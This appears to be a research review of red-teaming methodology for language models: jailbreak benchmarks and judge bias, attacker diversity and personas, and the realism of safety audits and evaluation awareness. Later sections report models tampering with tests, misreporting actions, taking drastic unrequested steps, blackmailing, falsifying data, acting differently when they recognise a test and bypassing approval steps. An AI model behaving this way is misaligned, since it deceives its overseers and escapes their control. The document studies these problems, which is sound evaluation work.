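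MultiBreak shows how much a measured success rate can depend on the judge. On the small DeepSeek model, its scripts succeeded 83% of the time according to Llama Guard and 27% according to GPT-4o mini. Both judges had helped to select the scripts. Two newer judges, which had not, gave 74% and 44%. The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because when people checked a GPT judge's verdicts on the DeepSeek replies, they found many missed successes and no false positives.

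Whether tailoring scripts to a model appears to help can even depend on the judge. In a smaller run of their pipeline, Song and colleagues made 880 scripts with GPT-OSS-20B as the only target and then sent them to GPT-5. Llama Guard classified 32% as successes, compared with 9% for the best of four older collections, which suggests a large improvement that transfers well. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the new scripts were hardly better, at 55% compared with 52%.

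Overlapping goals are a subtler problem, because the public lists contain goals taken from one another. Most of the trained attackers here used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, as training data. When Park and colleagues removed the JailbreakBench goals that overlapped with AdvBench or HarmBench, 55 of the 100 were left. AdvBench also contains near-duplicates. After Song and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a pool of nine lists, only 125 of AdvBench's goals remained. Some researchers set aside a random fifth of AdvBench for testing, but this doesn't guarantee that the test goals are unfamiliar to the attacker.

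*CoFiBreak* reports in its abstract a 71% transfer rate on Claude Opus 4.6 with ten attacks per goal. That rate covers all 520 AdvBench goals, and the attacker had trained on 80% of them. On HarmBench the rate is 53%. Crescendo, which has no training, did slightly worse on AdvBench than on HarmBench against the same model, so the AdvBench goals don't seem to be easier in general, which suggests that the CoFiBreak attacker overfitted to its training goals. But on GPT-5 mini its rate was 35% on HarmBench and 20% on AdvBench, so familiarity with the goals can't be the whole explanation.

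### Why selected scripts flatter new models

Suppose a tester has 1,000 scripts, each of which succeeds 10% of the time against a certain model. The tester runs each script once and publishes the 100 or so that succeed as a benchmark. Their success rate at selection is 100%. If the tester runs them again on the same model, only about 10 will succeed, because they succeeded the first time by chance and are no better than the rest.

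A new model with exactly the same weakness would also score about 10%. Anyone who compared this with the original 100% would conclude that the new model was far safer.

Real collections contain better and worse scripts, so selection does achieve something. If script i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected success rate on a second run, among scripts that succeeded once, is

Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

Suppose 900 scripts each have a 5% chance of succeeding on any run, and 100 each have an 80% chance. About 125 succeed on the first run, and 53% of those succeed again on the second, compared with 12.5% for the whole collection. If the tester kept only scripts that succeeded twice in a row, about 66 would remain, with an average true success rate of about 77%.

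MultiBreak's main collection has some protection against lucky successes, because a script had to succeed in at least 75% of the pairings of target and judge. But the pipeline also made it more likely that some script would pass by luck, because the attacker models wrote up to three scripts per goal in each round and a rewriting model produced five to ten alternatives for each uncertain script.

The run with GPT-OSS-20B shows why the second measurement matters. As scored by Llama Guard, the 880 finished scripts succeeded 36.5% of the time when retested on GPT-OSS-20B, the model they were made for, and 32.4% of the time on GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore did only slightly better than GPT-OSS-20B. Someone who assumed that the scripts nearly always worked on the original model would mistake their failure rate of about two thirds on GPT-5 for a sign that GPT-5 was much more resistant.

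Selected scripts favour new models partly because of luck and partly because they fit the particular weaknesses of the models used to select them, and a new model may have different ones. The same two problems affect real users' prompts if a developer collects them because an older model answered them badly.

#### How benchmarks age

Published benchmarks also become less reliable because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Xu and colleagues found that newer models resisted attacks on HarmBench goals much better than older ones. To check whether this was only because the newer models were familiar with the goals, they wrote new goals that overlapped little with HarmBench and repeated the attacks. On average, the 13 attack methods still succeeded much less often against OpenAI's o1-mini than against the older models. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark can't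 be the only explanation for the progress, which seems right.

Their figures do suggest that it was part of the explanation, at least for multi-turn attacks. ActorBreaker's success rate rose from 53% with HarmBench goals to 76% with the new ones on o1-mini, and from 35.5% to 50% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four older models the average rose by only about five points, so the new goals were not much easier overall. The new set seems to have only about 50 goals, which makes the individual figures imprecise, but the rise on o1-mini is too large to be mostly chance.

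Xu and colleagues also trained two older models on HarmBench to see whether this would reproduce the newer models' resistance. The published results can't show whether it did, because one model's figures on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 attacks, to the other model's figures on the new goals. One set is almost certainly a copying mistake.

#### Designs that guard against this

Some protection takes little effort. A tester can set aside a few target models, a judge and a set of goals before building any scripts, and use them only for the final test. The tester has to remove near-duplicate goals before the split, or the same request may end up in both sets. After using one run to select scripts, the tester can discard that run's success rate, run the scripts again and report the new rate. Every later test should also include the old model. In the example with 1,000 scripts, the old and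 new models would then both score about 10%, so the new model would not falsely appear to be an improvement.

None of this helps if the scripts no longer suit the models under test. Testers then need to generate new scripts for each model, using the same method and budget every time, or retrain the attacker. Retraining is practical for small open models, where Park and colleagues report that a full training run takes about 11 hours. Retraining against a commercial model takes thousands of paid calls, and the provider may block the account. New scripts also measure something slightly different, which is how well a model resists an attack built for it. To tell whether models have become safer over time, testers would have to build new attacks against the older models as well.

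## Measuring whether the conversations differ from one another

A collection of 10,000 test conversations can contain just one attack, worded 10,000 different ways. If a chatbot resists that attack, its developer learns nothing about its weaknesses to other attacks. Testers want diverse conversations so that they find more kinds of failure, and varied wording alone does little to help with that.

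Zhang and colleagues found that repeating one good strategy worked about as well as using many, so variety may matter less to someone who only wants a high success rate than to a tester who wants to know where a model is weak. In their work on the CoFiBreak attacker, Song and colleagues labelled the strategies in successful attacks on three leading models. The most common strategy was different for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, and the ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses on each model. Two testers who each used a single strategy could disagree about which model is safer.

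Conversations can differ in several ways, and a set can be varied in one of them and uniform in the rest.

| What differs | Two arithmetic conversations that differ mainly in this way |
|---|---|
| Wording | "My teacher says it's 398" and "Our maths instructor insists on 398" |
| Topic | One is about 17 × 24, the other about 23 × 31 |
| Strategy | One user cites an authority, the other just repeats the claim |
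| Simulated user | A worried parent and an impatient shopkeeper |
| Course | The chatbot gives way at once, or it holds out, wavers and then gives way |
| Failure found | The chatbot asserts a wrong answer, or it apologises for a right one |

### What the common measures miss

*Self-BLEU* measures how many of the words or word sequences in each text also occur in the other texts in the set. Researchers often report 1 minus self-BLEU, so that a higher score means more variety. If the measure counts single words, "My teacher says it's 398" and "My calculator says it's 398" look almost identical because they share four of their five words, even though the users rely on different authorities. "Our maths instructor insists on 398" looks very different from the first sentence because they share only the number, even though the argument is the same. *Distinct-n*, which *Pretrained Persona Mixture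 Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) defines as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, has the same weakness.

Embeddings handle paraphrases better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For k texts with embeddings x₁ to xₖ, the mean pairwise distance is

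d = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), adding up over all pairs

This average mostly reflects topic. Song and colleagues had a model write attacks that combined 50 goals with several strategies. With one embedding model, attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. The average fell to 0.65 when only the strategy differed and to 0.35 when only the goal differed. The researchers therefore remove the part of the embedding that identifies the goal. When they compared messages across all the AdvBench goals, CoFiBreak tied for fifth most varied of ten attackers before this correction and ranked first after it. The correction seems justified, but they had also trained CoFiBreak to increase the corrected distance.

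Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, so an attacker that learns to write longer messages can seem to lose variety even if its ideas are as varied as before.

#### The effective number

Suppose a set of 100 conversations contains 90 near-copies of one conversation and 10 that are unlike any other. Grouping similar conversations gives 11 clusters, which makes the set sound quite varied. The *effective number* takes account of how unequal the clusters are. If pᵢ is the share of conversations in cluster i, the entropy is

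H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.56

and the effective number is e^H, or about 1.7. By this measure, the set is about as varied as one with 1.7 equally common patterns.

The *Vendi score* does the same without clusters. *AutoPI* (2026) calculates it as exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by k, the number of texts. The score runs from 1 for identical texts to k for texts with nothing in common. If the 90 copies have a pairwise similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are one of 0.9 and ten of 0.01, and the score is again 1.7. The Vendi score depends on the embeddings, so topic and length can distort it too.

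For a developer who will examine all 100 conversations and wants to see each pattern once, 11 is the better figure. The effective number, 1.7, is more useful for judging how much of the testing effort went into repetition. Ten conversations drawn at random from this set would contain only two patterns on average.

Larger sets contain more patterns just because they are larger, so comparisons need sets of equal size. Song and colleagues use a method from ecology for this, called rarefaction. They shuffle an attacker's successes 80 times and calculate the average number of distinct strategies among the first n successes, for any n.

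#### Categories and failures

A simpler check is how evenly a set's conversations are spread across categories. Song and colleagues sorted the MultiBreak conversations into 26 categories of harm and divided the entropy of that distribution by ln 26, its highest possible value. MultiBreak scored 0.942, and four older multi-turn collections scored 0.680 to 0.843. However, the score doesn't measure variety within a category, so copying every conversation 40 times wouldn't change it. RedQueen, one of the older collections, does something close to this by putting each of 1,400 goals into 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations. Removing near-duplicates leaves only 656 of the goals.

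*ASPIRE* (2026) applies such measures only to confirmed failures. It uses both entropy and the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories. The index shows clearly when one category dominates but changes little with the number of rare ones. If the 10 unusual conversations in the example were all alike, the index would fall only from 0.19 to 0.18, while the effective number would fall from 1.7 to 1.4.

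Counting distinct failures comes closest to what testers want. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique validated failures and measures how far they are from known ones. But someone has to decide when two failures are the same. If a chatbot accepts wrong answers to both 17 × 24 and 23 × 31, a developer who could fix both with one change would probably count them as one failure. A strong target model can also leave too few successful attacks to compare. On the harder tasks against Claude Haiku 5.5, only one attacker in *AutoPI* succeeded at least twice, the minimum needed to calculate a distance.

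### Conversations that converge or part

Two conversations in a multi-turn test can start differently and then converge, or start the same way and then diverge. One common measure, from Xiong and colleagues, takes the distance between the two conversations' messages at each turn and averages it over all turns. The average doesn't show whether the conversations differed early or late.

| Pair of conversations | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Average |
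|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open differently, then converge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share an opening, then part | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If failures tend to come late, the second pair tests the chatbot in two different ways, while the first pair mostly repeats one test. Reporting the distance for each turn would show this difference between the pairs. The measure also leaves out the chatbot's replies, and it counts the same argument as different if one user makes it a turn later than the other.

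Conversations that share an opening can still differ from one another. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches simulated customer-service conversations from a common point. The more a branch's first message differed from the original, the more the rest of the conversation differed. A tester can therefore reuse one opening, which saves calls to the target model, and start the branches with dissimilar messages.

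Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, measured how clients' distress changed over the course of counselling chats. A model labelled the emotion in each of the client's messages, and the researchers converted the labels into distress scores. They then rescaled every conversation to 20 points and measured the distances between the resulting curves. Peer-support chats between real people had the most varied curves, ahead of all eight synthetic collections. One synthetic method produced a fairly wide mix of emotions and counselling strategies but the least varied curves of all, so counting only the labels would have made its conversations seem quite diverse.

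These chats weren't attacks, and the real ones all came from a single collection. The problem probably applies to attacks too, since a persistent attacker model can escalate in the same steady way while simulating many different users.

### Why attackers collapse onto a few patterns

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to vary its conversations. Suppose one pattern succeeds in 40% of attempts and another in 30%. Using both equally gives an average of 35%, while using only the first gives 40%. Because the reward scores each conversation separately, the hundredth copy of a success earns as much as the first. The best policy under this reward is therefore to use only the most successful pattern, so this collapse does not mean that the training failed.

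An attacker can collapse onto one pattern by chance, even when several are equally good. If only one of ten happens to succeed in the first round, training makes the attacker use it more often. The attacker then tries the other nine less often, so training has fewer chances to reward them. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) attributes this explanation to a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, who found that adding randomness or rewarding unpredictability barely helped. That may be because randomness changes an attacker's words more easily than its plan.

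Tava tracked a collapse in the variety of attacks during training. An attacker model learned to write single messages to a small target model, which was learning to refuse them. In three separate runs, the attacker's first-attempt success rate rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The average distance between its attacks on the same goal fell to 61–63% of the original level, or to 68–72% for attacks of similar length. Fiction and hypothetical scenarios accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

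The attacker's messages became less varied, but it didn't end up repeating a single message. Near-duplicates rose from below 5% to between 13% and 21%. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so an early check would have been misleading. Tava stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen far enough, which may somewhat exaggerate the decline. The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed target, so it can't show how much the target's training contributed.

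### Adding personas

One way to increase variety is to give the attacker a *persona*, a description of the person it should imitate. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to a quality-diversity search for single-message attacks. Some were experts in red teaming, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, with results averaged over six target models.

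| Personas | Success rate | Diversity (1 − self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert, the most successful | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Experts generated for each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated for each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fixed expert raised success the most, but its attacks shared a vocabulary, which lowered their diversity slightly. Generating new experts improved both success and diversity, while generating ordinary users gave the most diversity but hardly any gain in success. These results suggest that attacks can become more varied without becoming less successful, but the diversity measure counts single words. A yoga instructor and a truck driver could use the same strategy in different vocabularies and still raise the diversity score.

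Results for individual personas also seem unstable. The yoga instructor persona lowered diversity from 0.61 to 0.54 in the 2025 test, which used only GPT-4o as the target, but raised it from 0.592 to 0.633 in the 2026 test.

Deng and colleagues also watched 11 industry practitioners write their own personas and edit the attacks that a model generated from them. All 11 were surprised by some of the suggestions and said they wouldn't have thought of them. One said that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group, and the researchers warn that generated personas can be stereotypes. Participants had more successes if they edited the attacks more (a correlation of 0.79) and fewer if they wrote more personas (−0.68), but with 11 people these figures are only suggestive. Everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two other methods, so the study can't show that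 personas made them better attackers.

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) used personas to generate single-message attacks from scratch, whereas most methods rewrite existing requests. A scoring model estimated how many of six small target models each attack would break, and the attacker rewrote the low-scoring attacks. The two resulting sets had embedding-based diversity scores of 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.29 to 0.67 for five other methods. Some of this gap must come from topic, because of these methods, only AutoRed could choose its own subjects.

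AutoRed's harder set also had high success rates, including 82% on GPT-4o. But when the researchers asked eight models whether these prompts might lead to unsafe answers, six of the models flagged fewer than 20% of the prompts. Diao and colleagues conclude that the harm is well hidden. Alternatively, many of the prompts may be harmless and the judge wrong, in which case part of the diversity comes from ordinary questions.

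Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, tested personas and strategy hints separately. Personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per goal, and hints mainly increased the share of goals achieved. Using both took more calls to the target model, and how much the number of successful prompts rose relative to the extra calls depended on the attacker model. With Llama 3.3 70B, successful prompts per goal rose from 0.72 to 2.98 while calls rose from 56 to 90. With the smaller Granite 3.3 8B, successful prompts per goal nearly doubled, from 1.05 to 1.98, while calls more than quadrupled, from 37 to 169. The paper describes the extra prompts as more diverse, but the number of successful prompts would also rise if the extra ones were near-copies.

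### Rewarding variety in training

In CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues add two bonuses to the attacker's usual reward for success. The attacker writes a group of 28 conversations for each goal, and a judge model labels the strategies in each turn from a list of seven. The coarse bonus goes to conversations whose strategies are rare in the group. If most of the arithmetic conversations cited an authority, one that relied on repetition would earn extra. The fine bonus goes to conversations whose corrected embeddings are far from those of others in the group and of earlier ones in training, which discourages the attacker from reusing one template within a strategy. A conversation must pass a threshold for effectiveness to earn either bonus, so that the attacker isn't rewarded for conversations that are varied but ineffective.

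CoFiBreak's conversations were more varied than those of SEMA, a similar attacker with no diversity reward. CoFiBreak's diversity score was 0.363 on both AdvBench and HarmBench, while SEMA's was 0.174 on AdvBench and 0.197 on HarmBench. The two attackers succeed about equally often against Llama 3.1 8B, so the extra variety did little to reduce success.

Counting strategies from a separate list of 397 that was not used in training gives better evidence. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against the three leading models. A language model labeled the strategies, and some of the 397 entries may overlap, so the ratio is more reliable than the absolute counts.

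Too much emphasis on variety reduces success. In smaller tests with 30 goals, removing the effectiveness threshold raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 67% to 41%. Roughly doubling the weight of the bonuses lowered success within five attempts from 93% to 73%.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also rewarded an attacker for producing attacks unlike those in a reference set. This slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on new ones, which suggests that variety can reduce overfitting. But with some training settings, the attacker stopped working almost entirely, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

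### Diversity without a reference

None of these measures compares the test conversations with real ones. Suppose that among real users who dispute a sum, 80% cite a teacher, 15% a calculator and 5% a worksheet. A test set of 100 conversations in which every user cites a teacher has an effective number of 1 and covers 80% of real disputes. Another set of 100 conversations, each with a different argument that no real user makes, has an effective number of 100 but covers none of the real disputes.

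Diversity therefore counts as coverage only relative to a reference distribution, meaning a record or estimate of the conversations the test should represent. *CounselTraj* (2026) reports both diversity and similarity to a reference for 600 planned counselling dialogues. Their mix of conversational acts, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, had an entropy of 4.09, compared with 3.88 for an existing collection of counselling dialogues. The two mixes were also close, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.026, where 0 means identical. The low divergence makes the higher entropy more reassuring, because high entropy alone could come from acts that counsellors seldom use.

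A good reference for deliberate misuse is much harder to find. Makers of test sets often aim for even coverage instead, but real misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly across MultiBreak's 26 categories of harm.

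## Tests of whether a transcript can pass for a real one

A set of test conversations can have the right mix of topics and strategies and still mislead if each conversation is obviously a test, because the target model may recognize the test and behave differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model states it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

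Counting such statements is the simplest measure, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't mention it. Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask how likely it is to be a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found these ratings hard to use because Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings clustered at a few values and it confidently classed some real coding sessions as tests.

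They therefore relied mainly on a comparison in which a judge model reads two transcripts, knowing that one is a test and the other comes from a real user, and ranks them by realism. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as the real one. If the judge compares a test transcript with 25 real ones and picks the test 5 times, the test's win rate is 20%.

The ideal win rate is 50%, because a judge that can't tell test and real transcripts apart will be right half the time. A higher rate is no better. If it is 83%, anyone who reverses the judge's verdicts will identify the test 83% of the time. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judge audits of itself, the win rate was 66% for standard Petri audits and 83% after they revised the audits to seem more realistic. The standard audits already had more of what Haiku associates with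 real use than the real transcripts did, and the revision widened the gap.

### Which real transcripts to use

The score also depends on which real transcripts the tests are compared with. Kissane and colleagues' first set was 25 sessions from the lead author's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant. These were routine jobs, so a judge could do well just by picking the more dramatic transcript as the test. Their second set combined 10 Claude Code sessions with 20 conversations from WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT use. In 10 of the WildChat conversations the user wanted something harmful, and in the other 10 the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The second set is closer in subject to most safety tests but less representative of coding.

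A judge can also use differences that have nothing to do with realism. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge find one test among many real transcripts, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the test was much longer than the others. They expected pairwise comparisons to reduce this problem, but a judge comparing a 30-turn audit with a two-turn chat may still use length. Win rates from studies with different real transcripts therefore aren't comparable.

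### Attempts to make Petri's audits more convincing

Most attempts to make transcripts more realistic have used Petri, whose auditor model also simulates the target's environment. Anthropic added a realism filter in Petri 2.0, in which a classifier model sends any action that seems implausible back to the auditor to be rewritten before it reaches the target. Anthropic also edited the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later, less obvious points.

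The filter is meant to ignore suspicious features that belong to the task. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give the model that authority, even if this looks odd. Anthropic distinguishes these features from cues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results.

Anthropic measured the effect by how often models stated that they were being tested. For Claude models, the median relative drop was 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the edited seeds and 47.3% with both. With both, a model that had stated suspicion in 20% of audits would still do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic had also used stated suspicion to guide its edits, and acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence of how much unstated awareness fell.

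#### Better opening messages

To make the user's writing in simulated ordinary chats more realistic, Kissane's group, in companion work, had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe opening messages from WildChat, then had base models turn such descriptions back into messages. Base models can continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. The group trained two of them on thousands of pairs of descriptions and messages. It gave a third, Llama 3.1 405B, many examples in its prompt instead of training it further.

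The researchers gave the third generator to Petri's auditor as a tool. They ran 10 audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and compared the audits with 25 WildChat conversations whose users were in unusual or vulnerable situations. The win rate of opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, making them nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The win rate of whole audits didn't improve.

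The judge's written reasoning suggests an explanation. With the generator, the share of cases in which the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but it still cited the harmful subject matter and the tidy story arc. In one case, it wrote that people in a real mental health crisis seldom test a chatbot's reasoning so systematically.

A tidy escalation seems to be a more reliable sign of a test than a harmful subject, and making the sentences more natural won't hide it. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited the harmful subject but hardly ever a tidy escalation. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but this fits the finding that synthetic counselling clients vary less than real ones in how their emotions change over a conversation.

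#### Real materials for coding audits

The realism of a coding audit depends more on the surrounding files and tools than on the user's prose. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their five scenarios tested for reward hacking, which here means tampering with a failing software test to make it pass instead of fixing the code. Each scenario included a test that no honest fix could satisfy, and the user asked the target not to change the tests.

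Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge cited suspiciously clean sessions much less often, though it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of. Some of the library's code closely matched the scenarios, but in a separate check less relevant code worked almost as well.

The real materials did little for a scenario in which the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has a chance to prevent this, because the main problem was the situation itself. With the materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. A more detailed and plausible version of the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that version raised it to 19.3%.

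#### More computation

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, a copy of the target model criticises the auditor's drafts and chooses among them. They tested it on up to 149 seeds, and each target also judged realism. The last column shows the change in an overall misbehaviour score that two other models assigned.

| Target model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, revised drafts | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
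| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four win rates improved, perhaps partly because the same model chose the drafts and judged the result. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the test more than 90% of the time.

Petri Dish, the add-on that runs the target inside a real coding product, raised the win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining it with revised drafts worked better than either method alone for all five targets in that test. GPT-5.5's win rate, for example, rose from 0.1% with standard Petri to 3% with Petri Dish and 9% with both.

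The fairest comparison in the study started each audit with the opening message of a real Claude Code session, then compared the audit with that session. Both transcripts therefore concerned the same task, so the judge couldn't just pick the more dramatic one as the test. Even so, audits from the best single method passed as real less than 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Evidently, the way the auditor simulates the user or the computer still lets the judge identify the test.

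### Judges that favour the second transcript

Menon, working with a mentor at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that the verdict depends heavily on which transcript the judge reads first. The experiment compared 10 Petri transcripts with 10 from WildChat in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the Petri transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second. With Opus 4.5, it was 7 to 9 points higher. In one case Sonnet judged, in its reasoning, that a transcript was a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and genuine research work when it came second.

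Menon recommends balancing the order. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each in both orders.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The test wins in both orders | 12 |
| The test wins only when it comes second | 43 |
| The test wins only when it comes first | 3 |
| The test loses in both orders | 42 |

A researcher who always showed the test transcript second would report a win rate of 55% and might conclude that the tests were indistinguishable from real use. Always showing it first would give a win rate of 15%, and the average of the two orders is 35%.

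Averaging the two orders allows a fair comparison between two methods of making tests, but the 35% still overstates how realistic the tests are. The judge preferred the test in both orders in only 12 pairs, and its verdict changed with the order in 46. A judge that always picked the second transcript would give every test an average of 50%, so position bias pulls the balanced win rate towards 50% and makes poor tests look more realistic than they are. Researchers could reveal this by also reporting how often the verdict changes.

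This may help explain another of Menon's results. When the judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, no test had a higher average than any real conversation, which predicts that tests would win 0% of paired comparisons. But in balanced pairs, tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus.

Sonnet 4.5 also judged the coding audits behind the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%. That rise probably reflects a real improvement, since stated suspicion fell and separate ratings improved too, but the 32.8% may be too high. Menon also made tests with Kissane and colleagues' materials and had Opus 4.5 judge them in a pilot of 50 comparisons. Opus never picked the test, even in the favoured second position. But those tests were about shutdown and tampering with oversight, and may have been harder to make convincing than a debugging task.

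### Harmful subjects look like tests

Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another. It tended to rank the Claude Code sessions as most realistic, the WildChat conversations with vulnerable users in the middle, and the harmful WildChat conversations last. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An adversarial conversation may therefore have a low win rate because the simulated user is unconvincing, or only because the subject is harmful.

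Researchers could set a baseline by measuring the win rate of real harmful conversations against the same set. If those win 30% of their comparisons, an adversarial test that also wins 30% is about as convincing as real misuse, while one that wins 50% may be too mild.

The bias also means researchers can raise the realism score by making a test less harmful. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the revised audits drifted furthest from their seeds' instructions when GPT-5.5 was both target and critic. Those audits' average score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The critic seems to have caused this, because in a small follow-up the audits stayed closer to their seeds when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism instead. Realism also improved among audits that stayed close to their seeds, so the drift can't explain the whole gain.

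Some scenarios may always look suspicious. For the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a public report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic had another model rate how suspicious each audit scenario was. All of Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness were higher for the more suspicious scenarios. The suspicion may not matter if a real emergency would seem equally suspicious, because the test would then match deployment. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

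### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

According to OpenAI, a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it may misbehave in deployment whenever it believes nobody is. More realistic tests, which are harder for a model to recognise, should then find more misbehaviour, but the results so far are mixed.

Anthropic found that rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models after Petri 2.0's changes. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that Anthropic had made less obvious. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the realistic versions of the coding tasks. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more on them, but the error bars were large.

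Ahlqvist and colleagues found larger changes, but these seem to come from the content of the audits. The realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less blatant. In them, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm placed inside routine work, whereas in the standard audits the harm was stated openly and the model refused. Opus 4.8 became more sycophantic and more often reported actions it hadn't taken, which it has more opportunity to do in long tasks.

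GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the standard audits was mostly drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had found documented wrongdoing, someone had bluntly ordered it to stand down, and it couldn't reach any other human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, so its score fell. Because the two sets of audits differed in content as well as realism, neither the rises nor the fall in scores can show how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour.

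#### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers can also leave the scenarios unchanged and alter the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded this activity on prompts about being tested or observed and on matched prompts without that idea. The difference between the two recordings is a direction in that activity, which Anthropic weakened while the model went through 200 audit scenarios.

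One of three such directions, taken from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, had a clear effect. Weakening it reduced stated awareness and increased misbehaviour, especially accepting authorisation that the model couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. The model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway, though it rarely helped with weapons, as before.

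Anthropic repeated the procedure with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. Anthropic also chose scenarios with unusually high stated awareness, so the result probably overstates the effect on audits in general. Anthropic likewise described the apparent effects of evaluation awareness on the earlier Opus 4.8's behaviour as modest.

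In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research also reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

#### Models that treat the test as a game

Gemini doesn't fit this pattern. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports tests in which Gemini could falsify data, cheat at guessing a number or blackmail a fictional executive. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in runs where its reasoning clearly showed that it considered the situation artificial.

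The effect depended on how Gemini's reasoning described the situation. Gemini behaved better than average when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences. In one run, Gemini identified an ethics test and praised the cleverness of the puzzle, but still falsified the data.

This evidence is correlational, and Google DeepMind does not claim that the belief caused the behaviour. If the belief did cause it, a more realistic test would find less misbehaviour in Gemini, and some evidence supports this. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research codebases. The models showed little evaluation awareness and no scheming, except when prompts encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. Ahlqvist and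 colleagues cite another study of Gemini, in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave, though the reduction in nudges could explain much of that fall.

Evaluation awareness therefore probably hides a modest amount of misbehaviour in recent Claude models and may exaggerate it in Gemini. A tester can't assume that the real failure rate is at least as high as the measured one, or correct every model's result by the same amount.

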